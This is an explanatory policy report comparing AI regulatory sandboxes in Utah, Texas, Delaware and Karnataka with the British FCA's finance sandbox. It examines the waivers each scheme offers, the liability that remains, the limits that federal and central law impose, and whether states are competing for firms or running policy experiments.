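# State and Provincial Competition for AI Developers Through Lighter Testing Rules

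## What states can offer AI developers, and what they cannot waive

Under lighter testing regimes, some state and provincial governments let companies try artificial intelligence (AI) products on the public with fewer permits, duties or penalties than ordinary law imposes. In the United States, Utah, Texas and Delaware have set up or begun such schemes for AI since 2024. In India, the state of Karnataka passed an Innovation Authority Act in 2020 that covers new technology in general. A company that joins may do something for a limited time that the rules would otherwise forbid or delay, and it reports to the government on how the product performed.

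A state that excuses an AI firm from its rules can be seen as either competing with its neighbours for the firm or running a trial. The first view treats this as regulatory competition, in which governments set rules partly to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. If each state loosens its rules because the others have, all of them may end up with weaker rules than they would choose if the others kept theirs, which is known as a race to the bottom. The second view rests on the laboratory argument, the claim that all states can learn from the results when different states try different policies.

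Until May 2026, the stated purposes of Utah's scheme, in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), were to research the risks and benefits of AI and to "encourage development of artificial intelligence technologies in the state". Lawmakers have since changed "development" to "responsible deployment" in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) and kept the research purpose. Press coverage has focused on the research. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today to help lawmakers write* (Banta, 2026) describes officials studying which rules might be necessary while companies test under customised oversight. Stated purposes will not settle whether a state wants the firms or the knowledge, because a government can want both.

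In these schemes, "testing" means trying a product on real users under relaxed rules. AI developers also use the word for examining a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models that deal with this second kind of testing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups their provisions under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A sandbox in Utah or Texas relaxes none of those duties. The two kinds of testing overlap a little in Texas, where the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) extends to research, training and other work before a product reaches customers, but the program gives relief only from Texas rules.

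### The instruments

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which a government excuses specific participants from specific rules while they test a product, usually through temporary waivers. Utah writes its waivers into a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement, which specifies the rules or penalties the state will relax and the conditions the firm must meet.

Utah law ordinarily requires a doctor to issue prescriptions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*, an agreement with the state exempted the health company Doctronic from enforcement of professional licensing rules for one year so that its AI tool could decide on prescription renewals for 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription, and the company must still obey health-privacy and cybersecurity law.

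Relief can also be milder. Under the Utah Code, an agreement may give a firm time to correct a breach before penalties begin, or reduce its civil fines during the test. The state may instead sign a joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how an existing rule applies to the product. That may be enough for a firm whose main problem is uncertainty about whether a rule covers its software.

An innovation authority is a public body that can set up sandboxes and grant exemptions across many sectors. Karnataka has the clearest example. The Deccan Herald's *Regulatory sandbox* recounts that the state's previous government presented its authority as India's first such initiative to span all sectors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy comes close, since it can arrange relief from rules that many agencies enforce, but it handles only AI.

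Other instruments work without a supervised trial. A safe harbour protects any firm that meets a stated standard, without requiring an application. Texas has one alongside its sandbox. A firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review escapes prosecution if its risk management "substantially complies" with a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. A permanent exemption removes a whole class of activity from a rule. British payments law offered several by 2015, according to *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. One covered "limited network" products, such as a store card that works only in a single chain.

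A physical testbed provides a place or equipment for testing without changing the law. Examples include closed tracks for driverless cars and the computing facility that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, announced in 2024 with the chipmaker Nvidia so that US federal agencies could experiment with AI. The Datasphere Initiative, which studies data policy, calls such facilities operational sandboxes.

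A subsidy is money or help in kind. Singapore has given companies material support to try new AI systems. *Global AI Sandboxes* (Sentinella and Casovan, 2025) calls such schemes "innovation sandboxes" to distinguish them from schemes that relax rules. A government programme called a "sandbox" therefore does not necessarily suspend any law.

These differences affect whether a state is underbidding other states or testing a policy. Any of the instruments might attract a firm. But a safe harbour or a permanent exemption has no end date and need not include a duty to report results, so the state may never learn what its leniency did. A sandbox normally has an end date and a reporting duty, and the argument that states can serve as policy laboratories depends on both.

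### From British finance to American AI

The sandbox began in finance. The British Treasury asked the FCA to investigate whether companies could test products in a "safe space" without immediately incurring "all the normal regulatory consequences". The regulator reported in November 2015 that they could, and opened its scheme in June 2016. It received 146 applications in the first two rounds and supported 50 firms, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

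The FCA argued that when firms do not know how a regulator will treat a product, they launch it later and investors value the firms less. It cited estimates that this uncertainty could lengthen a product's time to market by about a third, costing about 8% of its lifetime revenue, and could cut company valuations by about 15%. Those estimates came from research on medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so applying them to finance was a guess. The report also had a competitive motive. Britain had half of Europe's promising "disruptive" financial technology start-ups, and it needed an attractive market and suitable rules to remain the continent's leading hub. The FCA's original scheme thus had the same mixture of motives as Utah's statute.

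To use the FCA's sandbox, a firm first submits a proposal. Officials ask whether the product is new, whether it offers consumers a good prospect of benefit, whether the firm needs a sandbox, and whether it has researched the rules and risks. The firm and the regulator then agree on the test's limits, measures of success and safeguards. The firm runs the test and submits a final report. After the regulator reviews the report, the firm decides whether to launch.

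The tools available to a firm depend on whether it is licensed. An unlicensed start-up can get a restricted licence that permits only the test. A licensed firm can get guidance on how a rule applies, or a letter promising no enforcement action. Only a waiver permits conduct that would otherwise break a rule. The FCA may grant one only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the regulator's own objectives. The FCA planned to issue the letters only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements.

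The FCA considered several ways to protect customers. Firms could recruit only people who gave informed consent, as in a clinical trial; customers could keep the same rights as anyone else; or firms could promise to compensate customers for every loss and prove that they had the capital to do so. The FCA preferred to decide case by case.

Other governments copied the model. By 2023 there were about a hundred sandboxes worldwide, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Tests usually lasted no more than six months. The OECD found that regulators commonly amended rules or issued new guidance afterwards, as expected under the laboratory argument. It also warned that differences in leniency between sandboxes could encourage forum shopping, in which firms pick the jurisdiction with the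 easiest terms.

American states likewise created sandboxes for finance before AI. When Sentinella and Casovan surveyed the field in August 2025, Utah was the only state with an AI sandbox in operation. Texas and Delaware had approved theirs, and legislators in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania had proposed bills. The European Union's AI Act requires member countries to take part in sandboxes.

Testing programs became harder to design when they expanded from finance to AI. A financial regulator mostly waives rules it wrote and understands, but an AI product may fall under medical, financial and privacy law at once, so several authorities have to agree before a test can start. Texas deals with this by requiring approval from its Department of Information Resources and from any state agency that would otherwise regulate the firm.

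### What remains in force

In 2015 the FCA rejected two broader exemptions as unfeasible because Britain was then in the European Union and the regulator could not waive requirements that came from EU law. States in a federation face the same limit, since they can suspend only their own laws. A firm must still follow national law and the law of every other state where it has customers. Private parties can also still sue it, unless the statute provides otherwise.

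The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, so states license doctors and write most of the law on accidents and contracts. When Congress acts within its powers, federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption.

India's Constitution sorts subjects of legislation into three lists. Only Parliament can legislate on the first, which includes banking and telecommunications. States legislate on the second, which includes public health and agriculture. Both can legislate on the third, where national law normally prevails in a conflict. The Karnataka State Legislature's *The Karnataka Repealing of Certain Enactments and Regional Laws Act, 2020* (2020), which is unrelated to AI, cites the second and third lists as the source of the state's power. Karnataka can grant exemptions only within that power.

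For an AI firm in the United States, the practical effect depends on its industry. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). Federal attempts to override state AI laws had so far consisted mainly of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Much AI-specific law is therefore state law, and a state can waive its own part of it.

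States cannot waive older federal rules on subjects such as medicines and securities. Texas requires applicants to prove that they comply with any applicable federal AI law, and a firm that wants relief from a federal regulation must seek it from the federal government. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a process for such requests. The law firm Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* singled out highly regulated industries as potential users.

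A state's promise not to enforce a rule may not protect a developer from private lawsuits. The Texas Business and Commerce Code stops the attorney general from pursuing charges, and state agencies from imposing fines or suspending licences, when a participant breaks a waived rule during the test. It does not bar an injured customer from suing. Utah's statute frees the state from liability for losses that arise from a participant's actions, leaving the firm and the customer to dispute them.

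A waiver can still weaken a customer's case. The FCA cautioned that its waivers might hamper claims for breach of statutory duty, because a customer suing over a broken rule has less to rely on once the regulator has suspended that rule. Claims for negligence or misrepresentation have a separate basis in general law.

### Location rules and customer rules

A firm can avoid a location rule by moving, because the rule binds only firms that operate in a place. A customer rule binds anyone who serves people there, so a firm that moves must still comply if it keeps those customers.

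The Cato Institute reports that Oregon has banned AI agents from using the titles of certain licensed medical professionals, such as registered nurse. Suppose a company in Portland sells a chatbot under the title of nurse. If the ban covered only companies operating from Oregon, the company could move to Idaho and keep using the title with its Oregon patients. Moving would not help if the ban covered every chatbot that serves people in Oregon.

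AI sandboxes mostly relax rules about serving customers in the state. Texas offers participants "limited access to the market in this state". Utah accepts applications from anyone who wants to use an AI technology there, and the eligibility criteria in the Utah Code cover expertise, money and plans for controlling risk but do not require a Utah office. A company from New York or Bengaluru could use a waiver to serve Utah patients while keeping its staff at home, which would bring Utah a product and perhaps some knowledge, but few jobs.

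A state's permit rule for road tests of driverless cars applies to anyone who tests a car on that state's roads, so a company can avoid it only by moving its cars, and the people who maintain and supervise them, to another state.

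## Karnataka's Innovation Authority

Karnataka reserves its exemptions for firms with a presence in the state, whereas Utah does not require an office. Karnataka's capital, Bengaluru, is India's best-known technology centre, and the state's lawmakers openly wanted to protect that position. The statement of objects and reasons, the official explanation that accompanies an Indian bill, cites "competition from other States" as a reason for the Government of Karnataka's *Karnataka Innovation Authority Act, 2020* (2020).

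The phrase is direct evidence that the government had its rivals in mind when it wrote the law. It is not evidence that the law drew any firms away from them. By January 2026, nearly six years after the Act passed, the Authority had not opened a working sandbox.

### How the law came about

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, proposed a sandbox law for start-ups in a 2018 briefing book of 15 legal reforms for Karnataka. That November, the chief minister, H. D. Kumaraswamy, presented the idea at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, the state's annual technology fair. He said a statute would give a new authority, headed by the chief minister, the power to relax legal hurdles for start-ups, according to Udayavani's *Innovation authority on the cards for startups* (2018). Priyank Kharge, the present minister for information technology (IT), also claims the idea, and told the Deccan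 Herald that it dated from his first term in the post.

Kumaraswamy left office in 2019 without creating the authority. The News Minute reported that his successor, B. S. Yediyurappa, revived the plan while promising to attract investment and jobs to smaller cities such as Mysuru and Mangaluru. His government enacted the plan through an ordinance, a temporary law that a state's governor can issue when the legislature is not sitting, and timed it for the 2019 Tech Summit. Vidhi advised on the drafting. The legislature replaced the ordinance with a permanent Act in 2020.

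The choice of an ordinance fits the competitive motive in the statement of objects. Ordinances are meant for matters that cannot wait, and no product trial was that urgent, but a summit attended by many investors is a good place to announce a new law.

The government also gave a reason for the bill that did not depend on competition with other states. According to The Hindu, it said when introducing the bill in 2020 that innovators whose products fall outside existing rules suffer "legal hardship", and that the state needed an interim framework because amending the law takes time. Vidhi predicted that freeing innovators from burdensome regulation would also encourage more of them "to set up shop in the state of Karnataka".

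Kumaraswamy, Yediyurappa and Kharge belong to three different parties, so opposition to the idea itself is unlikely to explain what followed.

### What the Act allows

A firm that wants an exemption applies to the Authority, which must consult and reach a decision within 60 days (section 10). If it agrees, it can exempt the product from a law or modify what the law requires (section 7). It could, for example, replace a licence with a duty to register and report. The relief lasts up to one year, and the Authority can extend it for one more (section 12). That is longer than most sandboxes in the OECD's 2023 survey allowed, since most ran tests of six months or less.

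Section 14 sets the conditions for entry. The firm needs an office in Karnataka, and the Authority considers the benefit and employment the product would bring. It cannot admit a product that poses a significant risk. In *Karnataka government eyes innovation push through Innovation Authority Bill*, Joshi described the 2020 bill as open to innovators from anywhere in India if they had business or operations in the state.

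These conditions are better evidence of what the state wanted than its general statements of purpose. A government that only wanted to know whether a product was safe would not care where the company's staff worked or how many people it hired. Karnataka required a local presence for a waiver, so a Hyderabad firm could not test on the state's residents and then leave with the results, as a New York firm could in Utah.

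However, the ban on significant risk stops the Authority, at least on paper, from attracting firms by accepting dangers that other states refuse. It also limits what the state can learn, because officials have most to discover about products whose risks are large or poorly understood. Much depends on who sits on the Authority, because a cautious one would turn those products away and a lenient one would have to decide that their risks were not "significant".

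The chief minister chairs the Authority, whose task under the Act's long title is "to promote and regulate" innovative technologies. The same politician courts companies and leads the body that judges whether their products are safe enough to test. In July 2026, Chief Minister D. K. Shivakumar asked chief executives to join in the state's next phase of growth, promising an AI university and affordable offices outside Bengaluru, according to the news agency IANS's *CM Shivakumar invites industry for Karnataka growth* (2026). If one of those companies later applied to the sandbox, Shivakumar would have a political interest in approving the application.

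The arrangement has a practical justification. A sandbox that covers every sector needs the transport, health and labour departments to give up some control over their own rules, and the chief minister can make them do so, whereas a small agency would struggle. But the FCA, which runs a similar scheme, could refuse a firm without answering to a politician who had just invited that firm to the country.

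The Authority can revoke a sandbox before its term ends (section 16), and section 25 provides for fines and compensation. Section 24 protects people who act in good faith under the law, which in practice covers officials who approve a trial that goes wrong.

The Government of Karnataka's *Karnataka Innovation Authority Ordinance, 2019* also barred the jurisdiction of the civil courts. Such clauses in Indian statutes usually keep judges out of disputes that the law assigns to a special body, so an injured customer might have to go to the Authority first. Another section required an annual report, and the next dealt with the confidentiality of information. Other states could learn from the report, but only from what the confidentiality section allowed it to disclose. There have been no trials under the ordinance, so nobody knows what the Authority would keep confidential.

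### An AI health service in Bengaluru

If a Bengaluru start-up wanted to let software renew prescriptions for common drugs, as Doctronic does in Utah, the Authority could remove only the obstacles created by Karnataka's own legislation. Section 2(c) of the Act limits "law" to state legislation.

| Obstacle | Source of the rule | Could the Authority lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration as a private medical establishment | Karnataka Private Medical Establishments Act, 2007 | Yes |
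| Limits on working hours at the start-up's office | Karnataka Shops and Commercial Establishments Act, 1961 | Yes |
| Only registered doctors may practise medicine | National Medical Commission Act, 2019 (central) | No |
| Many drugs require a doctor's prescription | Drugs and Cosmetics Act, 1940, and its rules (central) | No |
| Approval of medical software as a device | Medical Devices Rules, 2017 (central) | No |
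| Duties on the use of patients' personal data | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (central) | No |

The start-up could get simpler registration and more flexible working hours, but its software would still have no right to renew prescriptions. Utah could grant that right because American states license doctors. In India, Parliament has legislated on both the medical profession and medicines, so a Karnataka waiver would help this company much less than Utah's waiver helps Doctronic.

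The Innovation Authority cannot grant relief from central laws by itself. Under the Constitution, however, a state law on a subject open to both levels of government can prevail over an earlier Act of Parliament within that state if the President of India assents. The President acts on the advice of the national cabinet, so Karnataka would need the central government's agreement each time.

In his Deccan Herald interview, Kharge listed home delivery of petrol, gene editing, cryptocurrency and generative AI as candidates, but central law limits what the Authority could do for several of them. Central law governs the storage and transport of petroleum, central environmental rules cover genetically engineered organisms, and only Parliament can legislate on currency and banking. The Authority could remove any state or municipal rule that also stands in the way, but the firm would still face the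 central law.

Motorcycle taxis are a harder case. In January 2026, while discussing the planned amendments with the Deccan Herald, Kharge pointed out that the state had banned those of Rapido, an Indian ride-hailing company, and wondered what would have happened in a sandbox. Karnataka wrote the motor vehicle rules that restrict such services, but it did so under Parliament's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988, so lawyers could argue over whether they count as state legislation under section 2(c). The state's transport department could avoid the argument by changing the rules itself, without a sandbox, within the limits of the central Act.

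Karnataka may have no rule to lift for generative AI. A company that sells a chatbot for drafting emails breaks no state law. Kharge's 2025 description of the scheme adds to this problem, because he said it was for "any idea that's not illegal" but lacks a policy, and a firm whose product is already legal doesn't need an exemption. It might still want official recognition, which can lead to funding. Kharge recalled that the state could not fund the petrol-delivery company through Elevate, its grant programme for start-ups, because no rules existed for the business. By January 2026 he was describing a more conventional sandbox, with "reasonable relaxation of state regulations where required".

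### Why no sandbox opened

According to the Deccan Herald, draft rules the state published in 2020 would have charged start-ups and large companies between Rs 500,000 and Rs 4 million (about $6,700 to $53,000 at the time) to test a product. The lower figure could equal several months of an engineer's salary at a young company. Fees that high are odd in a law meant to help Karnataka compete with other states, though they might have paid for the experts in the Authority's technical secretariat.

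The draft never became final. Kharge blamed the previous government, which "brought in a law, but did not frame rules". But his party took power in 2023, and in 2025 he was still promising to begin operations as early as the following month. By then the plan was for the Authority to assess applications and monitor each trial closely. If a trial succeeded, the Authority could then recommend a policy change, a step that the laboratory argument depends on.

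No sandbox opened that year. In January 2026 Kharge told the Deccan Herald that the government had waited for national guidelines on AI because it did not want to contradict them. That month the state's IT secretary, N. Manjula, said officials were still working on the framework, according to Entrepreneur India's *Karnataka Innovation Act to Enable Regulatory Sandbox for Emerging Technologies*.

The wait for national guidelines can explain some months of delay in AI. It does not explain the earlier years, when the state had an Act but no rules, and it is irrelevant to petrol delivery and bike taxis. The narrow reach of state law may be a better explanation. If the Authority can lift few of the rules that trouble technology firms, few firms will press the government to open it. This is an inference, since no official has given it as a reason, but it would explain why governments of different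 parties readily announced the scheme and then left it inactive.

### The 2026 amendment

Kharge wanted to amend the Act in the budget session of March 2026. He said the law needed to take account of AI, and that the state would consult start-ups, industry, government departments and think tanks on the final framework. He described the aim as "decisively pro-technology while remaining accountable and safe". He gave racial bias in xAI's chatbot Grok as an example of what worried him.

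The March target passed, and the state changed its chief minister before the bill arrived. *Priyank Gets Home as Cabinet Portfolios Are Allocated* (Paniyadi, 2026) reports that Kharge kept IT and biotechnology when Shivakumar's cabinet was formed in June, and added the home ministry, which oversees the police. An August reshuffle gave science and technology to Ajay Singh. The changes listed in Prokerala's *Karnataka govt allocates portfolios, Shivakumar retains BDA, BMRDA* (2026) did not include a new IT minister, so the sandbox appears to have stayed with Kharge.

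The amendment bill was introduced in the legislature in early December, and it needs the legislature's approval and the governor's assent to become law. The title of Udayavani's *ಪ್ರಯೋಗದಿಂದ ಹಾನಿಯಾದರೆ ಸಂಸ್ಥೆಯೇ ಹೊಣೆ* (2026), published on 4 December, translates roughly as "If an experiment causes harm, the organisation itself is liable".

The effect of such a clause depends on what the customer must prove. People in India can already sue a company for negligence or complain under the national consumer protection law, and section 25 of the 2020 Act mentions compensation. A clause that only confirmed those rights would add little. If the bill makes a firm pay for any harm its trial causes, whether or not the firm was careless, participants would face greater liability than many ordinary businesses, even though the state had relaxed other rules for them.

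That would be a sensible bargain for a state that wanted to learn. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test carefully, or to stay away if it doubts its product. But the bargain fails when a company has few assets, because it can go bankrupt and leave its customers with nothing. For the liability to mean much, Karnataka would need to require insurance or proof of capital, which the FCA considered.

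A state trying to undercut its neighbours would be unlikely to make this the main feature of its law. The written rules for Karnataka's sandbox seem to have become stricter before it admitted its first firm.

### What rival states offer

Other Indian states have experimented with sandboxes, mostly in narrower fields. Maharashtra, whose capital is Mumbai, set one up for financial technology, as the Deccan Herald notes, and so did India's central bank and securities regulator. Telangana, whose capital Hyderabad competes with Bengaluru for software companies, announced one for blockchain businesses in 2022. Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy on safe and ethical AI instead set out checks for AI systems that the state's own departments want to use on the public. Andhra Pradesh has competed with land, allotting about 21 acres in the port city of Visakhapatnam to Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest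 IT company, for 99 paise (just under one rupee) in 2025.

Rules have mattered at least once in the competition between Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh for companies. In July 2024 Karnataka's cabinet approved a bill that would have reserved half of management jobs and 70% of other jobs in private companies for local people. Nasscom, India's software industry association, warned that companies might leave. Nara Lokesh, the IT minister of Andhra Pradesh, publicly invited them to move to Visakhapatnam. Karnataka put the bill on hold almost at once.

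Karnataka dropped the hiring quota while a neighbour was bidding for its firms, which looks like regulatory competition. But Karnataka's own employers were protesting at the same time, and they might have won even without Lokesh's bid. The quota also depended on where a firm was located, so it gave firms much more reason to move than rules about testing an AI product on customers do.

The dispute over Google was about financial incentives. In October 2025 the company announced it would invest about $15 billion over five years in a data centre and AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Kharge said Andhra Pradesh had offered incentives worth Rs 22,000 crore, or roughly $2.5 billion, including cheap land and water and the reimbursement of state taxes. On his figures, the state's taxpayers would cover about a sixth of the investment. Lokesh replied that some neighbours were already "feeling the burn". When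 Karnataka's politicians kept complaining, he mocked their state's infrastructure.

Kharge had an interest in making his rival's offer look reckless, so his figure warrants some caution. Still, neither minister treated permission to test AI on the public as the main attraction for companies. A data centre needs land, electricity, water and cables, and doesn't benefit from a waiver of a consumer rule. A small company with an untested medical product might value a waiver more, but Indian states have not yet visibly competed for such companies by offering exemptions.

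In September 2026, Karnataka was also planning a Rs 200-crore (Rs 2 billion) fund to back investors in "deeptech" start-ups, which build on new science or engineering, and a Rs 1-crore (Rs 10 million) grant for start-ups that set up in the state, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru Tech Summit to focus on mentoring startups, not just attracting investors* (2026). If each start-up received the full grant, it could pay the highest sandbox fee in the 2020 draft two and a half times over.

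On the day it reported the sandbox amendment, Udayavani also covered a bill to exempt industries from stamp duty, a tax on legal documents such as property deeds. The government was thus offering industry a tax break in the same week it proposed to hold sandbox firms liable for harm.

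## The AI sandboxes of Utah, Texas and Delaware

Utah has admitted at least four AI firms to its sandbox. Texas's sandbox law took effect at the start of 2026. Delaware's legislature has so far only told officials to design a sandbox, although the state often appears in lists of those that have one. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the resulting bill by 19 November 2026.

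### Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, runs the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, a program established by law. Through it, the office chooses AI topics to study (the statutory "learning agenda"), recommends legislation on them, and negotiates mitigation agreements with firms that want to test products.

The Utah Code requires applicants to have expertise, money and a plan for controlling risk, and their product must offer consumers a substantial benefit that may outweigh the risks. The application steps in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* include outside review, a product demonstration, red-teaming (attempts to make the system misbehave) and an insurance policy.

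The office can waive another agency's rule only if the head of that agency also signs the agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in effect since 6 May 2026, lets the courts, public schools and universities, and local governments sign too. The original Act provided only for state agencies, so it gave firms no clear way to get relief from a city ordinance or a court rule.

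Utah has no list of laws that an agreement may not relax. Customers therefore depend on the terms that the office negotiates, which must cover safeguards, limits on the test and any disclosures to consumers. These terms can be strict. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy required a doctor to check the first 250 prescription requests handled by Legion Health's AI before they went to a pharmacy. The doctors had to agree with the software more than 98% of the time, so they could disagree on four requests at most. For the next 1,000 requests, doctors review the decisions afterwards and the threshold rises to 99%. Random monthly checks follow. The AI must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

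The 2026 amendments strengthened some of these protections and weakened others. Each agreement must now specify any disclosures the firm owes consumers, and the office must tell a legislative committee every year which agreements it has signed. But lawmakers deleted the instruction that the office consider a product's relevance to the learning agenda when choosing participants. They also deleted its duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes. The repealed section in Counsel Stack's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* (2026) had required firms to keep records and report incidents immediately.

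The office can still put all these duties into an agreement and must still audit every participant regularly. Much now depends on the office's staff, because a director who cared more about recruiting firms than studying them could accept a product unrelated to the learning agenda.

The amendments also raised the maximum test length from two years to three by allowing two 12-month extensions instead of one. However, the Act expires on 1 July 2027 unless lawmakers renew it, according to Werner (2024) in *Utah Governor Signs Bill Establishing a Model AI Governance Framework*. A firm that signed in December 2026 therefore could not yet count on a full first year of testing.

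### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) created a sandbox and an advisory body, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code, firms apply to the Department of Information Resources, though secondary accounts disagree about which body takes applications. The department writes the application form and approves each test together with the firm's usual regulators. The council advises on the program and can recommend that the department remove a participant, but it cannot admit one.

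The Texas sandbox mainly lets people test AI "without obtaining a license, registration, or other regulatory authorization", although the department and the agencies can also waive other state rules. They cannot waive the Act's own duties and bans, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage suicide or unlawful discrimination. Applicants must assess how their product would affect consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would deal with any harm during the test.

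The statute sets few limits on the test. It does not cap the number of users, and the sandbox chapter does not require firms to tell customers that they are part of a trial. The department can add such requirements through its rules or as a condition of approval.

A Texas test can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for "good cause". The statute sets no maximum for extensions, so a firm that kept getting them would be almost permanently exempt from the licence that its competitors outside the program still needed.

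Participants report every quarter on the system's performance, on how they are reducing its risks, and on feedback from customers and others it affects. The department must protect their trade secrets. Each year the department tells the legislature how many firms are testing, how the products have performed overall, and which laws it recommends changing.

### Delaware

In July 2025 Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed House Joint Resolution 7, which directed the state's AI Commission and secretary of state to design a sandbox for agentic AI. Agentic AI is software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025) lists sponsors from both parties and a deadline of 2 January 2026 for the commission's report. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) acknowledges that the sandbox "requires actual legislation to become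 reality".

The commission's sandbox subcommittee worked on that legislation, and a 36-page draft followed in June 2026. It would need votes from three-fifths of each house's members. Lawmakers are expected to consider it in January 2027, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) goes beyond temporary waivers. It would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. Quinn compares the idea with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff since April 2026. The shop opened without any such law, but the draft would legally recognize the agent as the company's manager.

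John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that firms would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. He compared it to an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), whose owners do not automatically owe its debts. His comparison omits that a human manager who defrauds a customer can be sued personally, even when the company's owners are protected. An AI manager has no money of its own, so the customer has one fewer defendant to pursue.

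The draft partly compensates for this. The AIC must hold a minimum amount of capital, and its owner can lose the shield by failing to provide enough money or by using the company for fraud or other lawbreaking. The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, so a company could not defeat a fraud claim just by arguing that software has no intentions. But the secretary of state would set the minimum capital later, and a low minimum could leave injured parties with little to collect.

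Christopher Bruner, a legal scholar at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause. David Hoffman, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". The secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, responded to the concern about liability by saying the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. However, the drafter of her bill had described the liability shield as the reason to join the sandbox.

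Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee that studied the idea, argued that AI agents were already making transactions for which nobody was clearly accountable. That is a good reason to write liability rules, but it doesn't explain why they should come with a new kind of company, since lawmakers could make existing companies responsible for what their agents do.

A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide which firms to admit. Four legislators would also sit on the committee without a vote. A state agency could veto an exemption from any rule it enforces, but nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject a firm. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, which is short given that a single company might ask for relief from several agencies.

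Delaware's sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and each test could last up to 24 months, so a firm would have to start within about six months of the opening to get the full period.

### The schemes side by side

| | Utah | Texas | Delaware (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone who uses or wants to use AI in Utah | Anyone who wants to test an AI system | Legal entities organised in Delaware |
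| Who decides | The AI office and the head of each relevant agency, court or local government | The Department of Information Resources and each relevant agency | A committee with ten voting members, subject to an agency veto over exemptions |
| What the state can waive | State laws and rules that impede the use of AI | Licensing and other state rules | State laws, regulations and licensing requirements that the applicant names |
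| What it cannot waive | No specific list | HB 149's own duties and bans | Criminal and consumer protection law, and liability under the AIC chapter |
| Longest test | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 months | 36 months, plus extensions for good cause | 24 months |
| Reports from firms | As the agreement requires, plus regular audits | Every quarter | As the committee requires, plus prompt notice of adverse events |
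| Reports from the state | Every year | Every year | One final report, with optional interim reports |
| Limits on users | Set in each agreement | No numerical cap in the statute | Only organisations, not individuals |
| Disclosure to customers | Set in each agreement and by office rules | None specific to the sandbox | Seven items, including the end date and the liability shield |
| Who can still sue or prosecute | Private parties; the state, for breaches the agreement does not excuse | Private parties; the attorney general and agencies, for breaches of rules still in force | Private parties, with transaction disputes in the Court of Chancery; prosecutors |
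| Local presence | No office required | No office required | Registration in Delaware |
| Firms admitted | At least four | Unclear | None |

Unlike Karnataka, none of the three states requires companies to have a local office. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* covers anyone who makes a product that Texas residents use, wherever the company is located. A developer in Boston could test in Houston without hiring anyone in Texas.

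Delaware's requirement is mostly paperwork, since a company can register there and keep all its employees in California, as many already do. But registration is more valuable to Delaware than it would be to Utah. Taxes and fees from more than two million registered companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. If the AIC became popular, Delaware would collect fees even from businesses with no employees there.

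### A chatbot for tenants

Suppose a company in Chicago builds a legal help chatbot for tenants. A tenant uploads a lease and an eviction notice, and the chatbot explains whether the notice is valid and drafts a reply for the court. American states generally let anyone publish legal information but reserve advice about a particular person's case for lawyers. The chatbot may break those rules when it tells a tenant that her landlord gave too little notice.

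In Utah, the company would need a mitigation agreement that let the chatbot give such advice. The AI office could not grant it alone, because the state's constitution puts the Utah Supreme Court in charge of legal practice. The 2026 amendments let the judiciary sign agreements, but leave some doubt about who signs for it. The Act requires the signature of the person or body with ultimate administrative authority. That might be the Judicial Council, which runs the courts, rather than the Supreme Court, so a careful company would want the approval of both. It might also apply to the sandbox for new kinds of legal service that the Supreme Court opened in 2020.

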